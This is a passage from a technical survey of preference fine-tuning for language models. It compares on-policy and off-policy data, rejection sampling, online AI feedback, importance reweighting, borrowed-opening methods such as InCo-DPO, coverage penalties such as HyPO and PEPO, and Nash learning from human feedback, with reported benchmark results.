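Fresh samples don't always matter this much. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the value of fresh samples depends on how often the starting model already writes the best responses. They also separately tested the effect of lowering the probability of rejected responses, which DPO and PPO do but fine-tuning on winning responses does not.

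They built three tasks in which the true score depended only on a response's length, so they could measure success exactly. In the first, the shortest response was best, and the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. In the second, the best length was the dataset's average of 203 tokens, which the starting model produced often. The third again rewarded short responses, but they had cut 95% of the compared responses much shorter, so the data no longer resembled the starting model's output.

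| Best responses | Effect of fresher samples with PPO | DPO against fine-tuning on winners |
|---|---|---|
| Short, rare in the starting model | Faster and better | DPO much better |
| Average length, common in the starting model | No clear difference | Similar |
| Short, with comparisons cut to match | Faster and better, with wider gaps | DPO much better |

Tajwar and colleagues varied freshness by changing how many responses the policy generated before training on them. With a larger batch, later updates used staler responses. The labels always came from a reward model trained on the original comparisons, so fresh samples added no new preference information here either.

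Fine-tuning on winners can at most double a response's probability in one round, which helps explain these results. Doubling takes a response from 40% to 80%, but it takes one that starts at 0.1% only to 0.2%. A method that also pushes down bad responses can move probability much faster. On-policy sampling also helps, because once a rare response becomes somewhat more common, it appears in the next batch and the model can learn from it again.

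Tajwar and colleagues call both ingredients "mode-seeking" because they let the policy concentrate probability on some of the good responses instead of spreading it over all of them. In the length tasks where the best responses were rare, combining the two by running DPO on freshly sampled pairs beat offline DPO, PPO and repeated fine-tuning on the policy's own best responses.

Reusing samples did little harm to PPO, which did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one. This is probably because PPO excludes responses whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. Fine-tuning on the best of several responses, which has no such safeguard, improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many more.

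On real preference tasks, developers don't know in advance where the best responses are. Tajwar and colleagues point to evidence that annotators tend to favour much longer responses than models usually write. That would make ordinary preference training more like the tasks where the best responses are rare. In a test with Pythia-1.4B and a simulated annotator, fresher samples helped.

They also found that DPO can raise or lower the winners' probability. With Pythia-1.4B and pairs of its own responses, winners and losers both became less likely. With Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback, winners became more likely and losers less likely. The paper suggests that UltraFeedback's responses are easier to tell apart because they come from models of different ability. But the model, its size and the dataset all changed at once, so this comparison can't show what caused the difference.

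### Outside pairs that beat the model's own

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found a model that needed to be trained on other models' responses first. They trained three models with DPO for one or two rounds, using either UltraFeedback pairs or two fresh samples from the current model. Both kinds of pairs used the same prompts and were labelled by PairRM, a small preference model. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's own. The figures are length-corrected win rates in percent.

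| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Outside | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Outside, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 had already gone through preference training and always gained more from its own pairs. Zephyr had only been fine-tuned on example conversations. It gained more than twice as much from outside pairs in the first round, but after that its own pairs became far more useful. Two rounds on its own pairs left it 14 points behind the version that started with outside pairs. Phi-2, a smaller model, did slightly better with outside pairs throughout, but the differences of one or two points are too small to be strong evidence on 805 questions.

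Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In "preference injection", the model has learned little about which responses people like and rarely generates good ones, so it needs diverse data. In "preference fine-tuning", it can already generate good responses and benefits from high-quality data, which its own samples now provide.

They offer a simple way to tell the stages apart. The trainer samples responses from the model, compares them with the outside responses to the same prompts, and uses whichever source wins more often. Responses from the starting Llama 3 model won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. After a round of training on outside pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 66%. The check used 2,000 prompts and took about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

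The rule picked the better source in most cases but not all. After a round on its own pairs, Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons, so the rule favoured its own pairs again, but they raised its score by only 5.5 points, while outside pairs raised it by 8.5. With another loss, SLiC-HF, the rule favoured Llama 3's own pairs after a round on outside pairs, but training on them cut the model's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between SLiC-HF and DPO may be responsible, since DPO didn't produce a similar drop.

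### Separating quality, diversity and source

Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on a third set of pairs, written entirely by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to test whether diversity and quality matter independently of the source. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses in a pair come from one model, as with Zephyr's own pairs. The responses were also high quality, with a random one beating UltraFeedback's winning response about 59% of the time.

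| Pairs used for Zephyr | Gain as first round | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own | 5.6 | 12.5 |

At the start, Zephyr learned the most from UltraFeedback's lower-quality pairs, so quality isn't all that matters. It's less clear that diversity explains the result. Sun and colleagues measured diversity by the difference between the log probabilities a given model assigns to the winning and losing responses, which is closer to the gap within a pair than to the variety of the whole dataset. UltraFeedback combines responses from 17 models of very different ability, so it has both more variety and larger gaps.

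The Llama pairs helped Zephyr no more than Zephyr's own pairs did, which is also a problem for the rule that the better model's data should win. Llama 3 wrote far better responses than the starting Zephyr, with a win rate of 24.6% compared with 8.1%, so its responses would almost certainly have won the comparison.

These results are some of the best available evidence that the source of the pairs itself matters. Before the second round, Zephyr scored 20.8% on the benchmark, slightly behind Llama 3. Training on its own pairs raised Zephyr's score by 12.5 points, while training on Llama's pairs raised it by only 8.6. Llama's advantage in quality apparently didn't make up for the pairs coming from a different model. However, each setting seems to have had only one training run, and the two sets of pairs may differ in other ways.

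Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) make a broader comparison in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. They mainly study QRPO, which learns from each response's own score instead of from pairs, but they also trained DPO and two other pair-based methods on the same choices of data. One choice was the responses already in the dataset. For the others, the model wrote six responses to each prompt, and the pair was either the best and worst of these or two chosen at random.

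They used two datasets. Magpie-Air's answers come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was stronger than both models being trained. UltraFeedback's answers were worse than those models' own. The table gives the DPO results as scores from the reward model ArmoRM, multiplied by 100.

| Model and dataset | Before DPO | Dataset pairs | Own, best and worst | Own, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 15.2 | 19.0 | 17.6 | 18.0 |
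| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 16.0 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 12.9 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 13.5 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.6 |

The models' own responses did better on UltraFeedback, as we would expect if models learn little from a weaker outside source. On Magpie-Air, dataset pairs did better for the other model but not for Mistral. When Matrenok and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on Magpie-Air's winning answers, dataset pairs did slightly better for Mistral too.

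This first step also helped the models learn from their own pairs. It raised Llama's score with its own random pairs from 18.0 to 19.1, about the same as with dataset pairs alone. The model could apparently learn much of what the stronger writer had to teach by imitating it, then improve further by training on its own responses. Fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's winners, however, lowered both models' scores before DPO began, and neither model then did better with its own pairs than it had without this step.

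Pairing the best response with the worst makes the gap within a pair as large as possible without changing the source, but it had little effect. Including the runs with the extra fine-tuning step, best-against-worst pairs beat random pairs in six of eight DPO comparisons, though never by more than 0.3 points, and they lost one of the other two by 0.4. For the other pair-based methods, some differences were larger, in both directions. These are small differences between single training runs, each with its own best settings, so they don't establish that either kind of pair is better.

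### Learning from two weaker models

A larger quality gap between the two responses seems to matter more when they come from other models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that training on two poor responses can improve a good model, as long as one is clearly better than the other. In an early test, it removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining preferred responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

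A simpler experiment measured the number of bold section headings per answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 before it was trained on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 against 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning taught the model to use roughly as many headings as its examples did, while DPO taught it that more headings are better. No pair had a losing response with too many headings, so the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With headings this is only silly, but the same could happen with any feature that separates winners from losers, such as length or a confident tone.

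The paper's main test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the fine-tuned model from which Tülu 3's developers began preference training. The developers' preference data included responses from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o rated the responses at a cost of about $10,000. The cheaper recipe took every preferred response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one, without using a judge.

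| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3's own data | 63.0 |

The best of these pairs includes Qwen 2.5 3B, which averages about the same as the learner (57.5) but scores twice as high on competition mathematics (63.1 against 31.2). Some of the learner's improvement in mathematics could therefore have come from a model that is better at it. The pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B are better evidence for the hypothesis, because that model averages 45.8, more than 11 points below the learner. It scores 66.2 on school mathematics problems, yet its pairs raised the learner's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

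Always preferring the larger model's output is a crude rule, but GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, so using it as a judge did not improve the average. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where it did about as well as training on that model's original preference data (55.0 against 54.8).

To separate the effect of response quality from that of the quality gap between winner and loser, the paper tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. The learner's results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better winners also helped until they roughly matched the learner's own level, but added little beyond that. Fine-tuning, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger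 model, and it kept improving as that model got stronger.

If random pairs already had a large enough gap, this levelling-off might help explain why choosing the best and worst of six responses made so little difference for Matrenok and colleagues. But they scored responses with a different model and on a different scale, so we can't check this directly. Tang and colleagues, who found that a larger gap didn't help, used much smaller models and a different loss.

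### Why a difference can teach more than an example

Fine-tuning on a response teaches a model everything about it, including its mistakes, while training on a comparison cancels out whatever the two responses have in common. Suppose two weak models both write clumsy explanations, but the better one checks its arithmetic more often. A model that imitates the better one learns both habits, but a model that learns from the comparison mostly learns to check its arithmetic, because clumsiness doesn't distinguish the winner from the loser.

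*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proves a version of this for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each classifier is a list of numbers, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its list and the true one. A student learns to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher to those of a weaker one. On average, each training step moves the student in the direction of the stronger teacher's list minus the weaker teacher's, after both lists are scaled to length 1.

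In the following example, the true list is (1, 0, 0), so the first number measures skill and the other two measure different kinds of error.

| Classifier | Skill | Error A | Error B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 79.5% |
| Stronger teacher | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 70.5% |
| Weaker teacher | 0.28 | 0 | 0.96 | 59.0% |
| Stronger minus weaker | 0.32 | 0 | −0.16 | |
| Student plus the difference | 1.12 | 0.6 | −0.16 | 83.9% |

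If the student imitated the stronger teacher for long enough, its accuracy would fall to 70.5%. Adding the difference between the teachers instead raises its accuracy to 83.9%, because the teachers make much the same error and most of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

This can also go wrong when the stronger teacher makes the same kind of error as the student and the weaker one doesn't. Suppose the stronger teacher is (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead. Both teachers are as accurate as before, but the difference between them is now (0.32, 0.8, −0.96). Adding it to the student increases the student's existing error and lowers its accuracy to 68.6%.

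The theorem rules this out by requiring that the useful part of the difference outweigh any part that reinforces the student's errors. It also requires training to stop before the teachers' other errors build up. The paper argues that in very high dimensions, most pairs of teachers meet the first requirement, because unrelated errors are unlikely to point in the same direction. But the assumption that errors are unrelated is doubtful for language models, which learn from much of the same text and may well share their mistakes.

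Among the 21 pairings, preferring Qwen 72B's responses to those of Qwen 32B or 14B made the learner worse than it was before training. Both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely during training. The paper suggests that the rejected responses were much better than anything the learner would write, so lowering their probability discouraged good behaviour. The gap between the two models was also small in both pairings, and the paper leaves open which other properties of a pair matter.

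A loser from a very weak model should avoid this problem. The Olmo 3 recipe takes winners from Qwen3 32B and losers from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one fiftieth of the size, so the gap in quality is large and making the losers less likely removes little that the learner does well. The 21 pairings suggest that winners from a smaller model might have worked nearly as well, at least for a learner like Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

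### Where current models' pairs come from

Developers who describe their preference data use different sources. Olmo 3 was trained on pairs from other models, while LLM-jp-4 used its own. Meta trained its Llama 3 models with several rounds of DPO, and Matrenok and colleagues note that each round sampled new responses from the latest model and updated the reference policy.

Many developers now combine sources of responses across stages of training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Large Language Model Post-Training* and describe recent systems that mix training on outside examples, preference optimisation, online reinforcement learning and later transfer from a teacher model. They argue that outside responses can introduce behaviour the model wouldn't reliably produce, while its own responses let the trainer correct what it already does. Zephyr's results fit this argument,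 since outside pairs helped it most at first and its own pairs helped most afterwards.

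## Corrections for data drawn from the wrong distribution

When preference comparisons come from the wrong models, a trainer can sample new pairs from an estimate of the target distribution or from the current policy, or reweight the old pairs. The trainer can also combine text from two models in one response, or change the loss so that the policy avoids responses the data don't cover.

### Drawing pairs from an estimate of the target

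The trainer can't sample the target policy π* directly, but rejection sampling can approximate it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, use this idea in a method called RSO, which has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the existing human comparisons.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and score them.
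3. Accept each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score among the remaining candidates, until there are eight.
4. Pair the accepted responses, label the pairs with the reward model and train on them.

The acceptance rule comes from the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Dividing this ratio by its largest value cancels Z(x) and keeps the acceptance probability at or below 1. In the earlier three-response example, exp(r) is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Drawing 100 samples from the starting model with β = 1 gives the following:

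| Response | Samples | Acceptance probability | Accepted | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 25% |
| B | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 37.5% |
| C | 60 | 0.25 | 15 | 37.5% |

The last column is exactly π* at β = 1. With β = 0.5, the acceptance probabilities are 1, 1/4 and 1/16, so about 21 of the 100 samples are accepted. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring responses are accepted, which is ordinary best-of-n selection.

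With 64 candidates, the match is only approximate. Keeping eight of the 64 can make a response at most eight times as common, and a response that the starting model writes once in 10,000 tries will rarely be among the candidates.

Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on three kinds of pairs. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the smaller model's answers to the reference answers.

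| Training pairs | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Original human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| Starting model's samples, labelled by the reward model | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% |

In dialogue, switching to the starting model's own samples produced nearly all the gain, and rejection sampling added little. Human raters saw a larger benefit when choosing among the three models' summaries, picking RSO's 48% of the time, the first model's 21% and the second's 10%.

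The extra sampling and scoring took less than a tenth of the total training time. RSO did best with β = 0.5 in the acceptance rule, out of the values tested from 0 to 5. Relying only partly on the scores makes sense, because the reward model ranked only 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs correctly.

### Fresh pairs from the current policy

RSO samples once, before training, so its pairs don't change as the policy does. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collect a new pair for each prompt at every step. The current policy writes two responses, a larger language model chooses between them, and a DPO step on that pair updates the policy. Each pair requires two generations and a call to the larger model.

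PaLM 2-XS was trained with the much larger PaLM 2-L as annotator. Human raters preferred the summaries from online DPO 64% of the time and those from offline DPO 8% of the time, and the rest were ties. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness. Offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

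This comparison changes both the responses and the labels, since the offline runs used the original human labels. The Google DeepMind experiments with IPO are better evidence that fresh responses help on their own, because all the preference information in them came from the offline data.

The annotator's instructions also affect what the policy learns. When Guo and colleagues told the annotator to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the annotator's choices with scores, which carry more information, and reports better results than with online AI feedback.

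A reward model can label new responses more cheaply than human annotators, but its labels have to be accurate. If it learned from old pairs, using it to relabel fresh samples moves the distribution problem from the policy's data to the reward model's. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured this on four simulated tasks with known true scores. Its reward models learned from 50,000 comparisons and stayed fixed while the policy trained. Their accuracy on the policy's new responses generally fell, at some points to around 50%, no better than guessing.

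Discriminator-guided DPO (D2PO) keeps the reward model up to date with a small number of new labels. The policy generates many pairs, and the reward model, or discriminator, labels them for DPO. Occasionally, the true annotator labels a few pairs, usually those on which the discriminator is least certain. The annotator's labels train both the policy and the discriminator, but the discriminator never trains on its own labels.

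In the simulated tasks, the annotator supplied 1,000 to 4,000 labels during training, and the discriminator supplied 16,000 to 64,000. On a task that rewarded responses for including words from a list, D2PO needed about 100 new annotator labels to reach a score that took about 300 without the discriminator. D2PO had no clear advantage on arithmetic.

D2PO's results for chat are mixed. It raised Llama-2-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 7.3% to 8.3% when GPT-4 was the true annotator, but lowered it to 6.3% when the annotator was Eurus, another reward model. Keeping a discriminator accurate about its annotator's preferences doesn't help if those preferences differ from the evaluator's.

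*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) divides the work similarly. It uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the policy and the routine grader, and Claude Opus 4.5 as an expert that gives the grader written feedback on a limited number of outputs.

### Why one round can make the next more informative

Kim and colleagues explain why fresh preference pairs can help even without a special exploration method. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so its next responses cover the target better and comparisons between them are more informative.

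Let r_k be the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after k rounds, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance r. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of dimensions, one round of DPO on n fresh comparisons gives

r_{k+1}² ≈ C(r_k)/n

This example uses C(r) = e^(2r), a general upper bound from the paper, and a starting distance of 3, so the coverage term starts at about 403. The table contrasts collecting 1,000 fresh comparisons each round with collecting the same total from the starting policy.

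| Total comparisons | Distance, fresh pairs each round | Distance, starting policy's pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| 2,000 | 0.060 | 0.449 |
| 3,000 | 0.034 | 0.367 |

Reaching 0.034 with pairs from the starting policy alone would take about 360,000 comparisons. Kim and colleagues' lower bound applies to any method that learns only from those pairs, so this gap isn't specific to DPO. Under the bound, reaching a distance of ε can take a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε², where C is the coverage term at the starting distance. On-policy DPO needs about C log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger, where R is an upper bound on the distance between the target and the starting policy.

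Fresh sampling has no advantage in the first round, when both methods learn from the same responses. With batches of 40 in this example, the first estimate would be 3.2 from the target, which is worse than not training. Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, Kim and colleagues find that the best schedule uses large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the policy must be precise.

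They also propose drawing half the responses from a fixed distribution that spreads them across all the features that affect scores. In theory, two rounds are then enough, no matter how poor the starting policy's coverage is. But finding this distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt.

The theory assumes that Bradley–Terry holds, that scores depend linearly on known features, and that the policy can represent the target exactly. It also assumes that the annotator's labels reflect the true preferences. If they don't, the policy converges to the annotator's preferences instead, and repeated rounds may be unstable in practice.

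### Reweighting old pairs

Reweighting needs no new responses or labels. It relies on an identity for averages:

E_{y∼π}[f(y)] = Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) [π(y)/μ(y)] f(y) = E_{y∼μ}[ (π(y)/μ(y)) f(y) ]

Multiplying each response's contribution by the importance weight π(y)/μ(y) therefore turns an average over the data into an average over the policy's responses. For a pair of independently sampled responses, the weight is

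w = π(y_w|x) π(y_l|x) / [ μ(y_w|x) μ(y_l|x) ]

The probabilities of the prompt and the label are the same under both distributions, so they cancel. Suppose μ produces responses A, B and C 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and the policy produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The individual weights are 5, 1 and 1/3, so a comparison of A with B counts 15 times as much as a comparison of B with C.

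Weighting is harder for long responses because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. Suppose that at every token μ gives two words a probability of 50% each, while the policy gives them 60% and 40%. Each token's weight is then 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight under μ is 1.04. For a pair of responses with T tokens each, the average squared weight is 1.04^(2T). Dividing the number of pairs by this figure gives roughly the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative.

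| Tokens per response | Average squared weight | Effective number of pairs out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 46,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 2,550 | 39 |
| 200 | 6.5 million | less than 1 |

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply these weights to the reward model. They pause reinforcement learning several times to retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, weighted for the current policy. The weighting matters when no available reward model matches the annotators exactly, because the unweighted fit is then a compromise that favors accuracy on the starting model's responses.

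Raising each weight to a power η between 0 and 1 reduces the variance. With η = 0.5, the 100,000 pairs of 100-token responses have an effective sample size of about 13,000 instead of 39. But the weighted data then represent a distribution between μ and π, so the correction is incomplete.

With the full weights, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses provably approaches the lowest achievable value as the data grow. The error bound is proportional to the largest weight, which can be enormous for long responses. In tests on summarisation and chat, the method did better than ordinary PPO and DPO.

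The trainer also has to know μ(y|x). That's easy when the starting model wrote the data, but not for UltraFeedback, because outsiders can't compute the probabilities GPT-4 gave its responses. Maximum preference optimisation, a 2023 method, also starts from importance sampling but uses it to train the policy directly, without a reward model.

Weighted preference optimisation, described in *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), does not use μ, so the trainer doesn't need to know it. The method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by π(y_w|x)π(y_l|x). *WPO* justifies this weight by imagining that the current policy repeatedly generates pairs and the trainer keeps only those labelled in the dataset. Each labelled pair would then appear in proportion to this product.

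Ackermann and colleagues object that the weight is right only if the data came from a uniform distribution. If the policy and μ are the same, the data are already on-policy and every response should have a weight of 1. But if both produce A 10% of the time and C 60%, the product gives C six times the weight of A, although C is already six times as common in the data.

WPO changes the weights in two ways that reduce this problem. It takes a geometric mean over tokens, so long responses don't get vanishingly small weights. It also divides each token's probability by Σ_v π(v)², the average probability of a token that the model samples at that point. If the model is split evenly between two words, this average is 0.5 and either word gets a weight of 1. If it's split 90% to 10%, the average is 0.82, and the words get weights of about 1.1 and 0.12. The model's own responses therefore get weights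 near 1, even when the model is uncertain. The adjusted weight measures how closely a response resembles the model's own writing, and is no longer an importance weight.

Zhou and colleagues compared WPO with DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaging five runs. The "mixed" data combine the model's own responses with those of other models.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, outside pairs | 20.6% | 28.2% |
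| WPO, outside pairs | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| DPO, mixed data | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| WPO, mixed data | 42.0% | 45.8% |

Reweighting the outside pairs improved results by about 4 to 6 percentage points, but training on the mixed data improved DPO by 16 or 17. A trainer who can generate and label new responses will probably gain much more from that than from reweighting. Zhou and colleagues also found that using the model's own outputs as losers mattered more than using them as winners, which fits the evidence that lowering the probability of already unlikely losers can damage a policy.

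### Borrowing the first few words

Another way to combine sources is within a single response. In *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a stronger model writes the first few tokens and the model being trained writes the rest. The trainer collects five such responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and pairs the best with the worst. The method assumes that a good opening leads to a good response. In a test on Llama 3 responses, the reward for the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the whole response, although some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which raises the correlation.

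The main tests used UltraFeedback prompts and openings of two to eight tokens from Qwen2.5-72B. The first two columns of figures show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last two show the reward model's scores for Gemma's training responses and WPO's measure of how similar those responses are to Gemma's own writing.

| Training pairs for DPO | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma, average reward | Gemma, similarity |
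|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 47.9% | – | – |
| Qwen's responses | 46.9% | 65.8% | 0.151 | 0.54 |
| Own responses | 48.1% | 68.4% | 0.147 | 0.91 |
| Qwen's opening, own continuation | 50.6% | 71.9% | 0.150 | 0.90 |

The openings gave Gemma's responses most of Qwen's reward advantage with almost no loss of similarity. However, Wang and colleagues tuned the settings for InCo-DPO but used recommended settings for training on the model's own responses, which may account for some of the gain.

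One of their examples also shows how much the method relies on the reward model. The prompt was to describe an event where "you" had made a positive impact on someone's life. Gemma answered that a language model has no personal experiences and got a reward of 0.08. When given Qwen's opening, "A few years ago", it made up a story about volunteering as a tutor and got 0.23. Training on this pair would teach the model to invent personal experiences.

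Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler mixture that always made the outside response the winner and the model's own response the loser, dropping every pair in which the outside response had the lower reward. This mixture did worse than using only the model's own responses. They suggest that the filtering distorts the preferences by removing the cases where the model's own response was better.

Which model wrote each response may also matter. If another model writes every preferred response and the trained model writes every rejected one, the trained model can lower its loss by learning to sound like the other model, whether or not its answers improve. The successful recipes that always prefer a larger model's response to a smaller one's don't use the trained model's own responses as the rejected ones.

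Asking Gemma to rewrite Qwen's full responses gave text with a similarity of only 0.68. On these responses, WPO scored 75.7% and DPO scored 68.4%, a difference of 7.3 points, compared with only 1.2 points with the borrowed openings. This fits the idea that reweighting helps more when the data differ more from the model's own writing. But on Llama 3, with the same borrowed openings, WPO scored 37.4% and DPO scored 50.6%, so WPO isn't a reliable improvement.

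### Caution about uncovered responses

Some corrections leave the data unchanged and limit what the policy can do where the data are sparse. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a penalty, λ KL(π ‖ π_ref), estimated from responses the policy generates during training.

These responses need no labels, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities under the two models. In Song and colleagues' counterexample for DPO, the penalty would be infinite for a policy that generated the unseen response C. They prove that HyPO, like RLHF, needs only local coverage. However, HyPO requires generating text during training. It also relies on π_ref, so it gives little protection if π_ref often generates responses that the comparisons don't cover.

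Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes DPO's implicit reward to

β [ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

With the added ratio, a response needs a much higher learned score to gain a lot of probability. If a response starts at π/π_ref = 1 with β = 0.1, and an error raises its learned score by 1 while the normalising term stays fixed, DPO's formula increases the ratio to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while χPO's increases it to about 8.8. An overrated response is therefore much less likely to dominate the policy's outputs.

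In theory, χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. But *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) points out that this guarantee assumes the compared responses came from π_ref. The paper's method, PEPO, drops that assumption. It divides the comparisons into L parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

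For example, suppose two policies give the following probabilities, leaving out a correction that puts them on a common scale.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Policy 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Lower of the two | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| PEPO | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Only one policy gives C a high probability, which suggests that the data contain little evidence about it, so PEPO rarely produces it. To sample from the combined distribution, the trainer can draw from policy 1 and accept each response with probability equal to the lower of the policies' probabilities divided by policy 1's. This accepts A and B every time and C one time in eight. Sampling becomes slow when the policies' probabilities differ greatly, so the large-scale experiments combined them one token at a time instead.

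Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. PEPO's best win rate against the starting model was 76.1% for Llama 3 8B and 87.2% for Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off.

The proof doesn't cover the version used in these experiments. It requires exact sampling from the combined distribution and treats every prompt and response separately, so the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of possible responses. Barla and colleagues leave open whether the same guarantee is possible for more general policies when the data distribution is unknown. PEPO also has to run several policies to generate each response, and because it doesn't produce a single trained model, it can only be the last stage of training.

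## When the model supplies its own competitors

Fresh samples keep the comparisons close to what the model writes, but they also mean that the model's outputs are compared with its own. The anchor then changes whenever the model does, so the same win rate can reflect different levels of quality. For example, a model compared with an exact copy of itself wins half the time, however good or bad it is.

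Beating the previous version doesn't guarantee progress either. Suppose annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 3 to response 1, each 80% of the time. A model that always gives response 1 loses to one that always gives response 3. That model loses to one that always gives response 2, which loses to the original. Each new version beats the previous one 80% of the time, but after three rounds the model is giving response 1 again.

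Zhang and Ranganath describe this kind of training as a game in which the model and the anchor each try to maximise their own h-win rate. With h(p) = p, the two payoffs always add up to 1, so one side gains what the other loses. With h = log, the sum varies with annotators' preferences. It is −1.39 if they split evenly on every pair and −1.83 if they prefer one side 80% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath see no reason to study only the constant-sum version, since pleasing annotators does not inherently require one side to lose what the other gains.

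### Nash learning from human feedback

The constant-sum version with h(p) = p comes from Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They look for a policy that no other policy beats:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the average probability that annotators prefer a response from π to one from π′. One player chooses π and the other chooses π′. Since the game treats both players alike, the highest win rate either can guarantee is 50%. If both play π*, neither can do better by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

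In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. In the earlier example with a bulleted list, a clear paragraph and a clumsy one, it always gives the list, which beats each of the other two responses 55% of the time. The sampling distribution μ does not appear in the definition, so making clumsy paragraphs more common in the data would not change the equilibrium policy.

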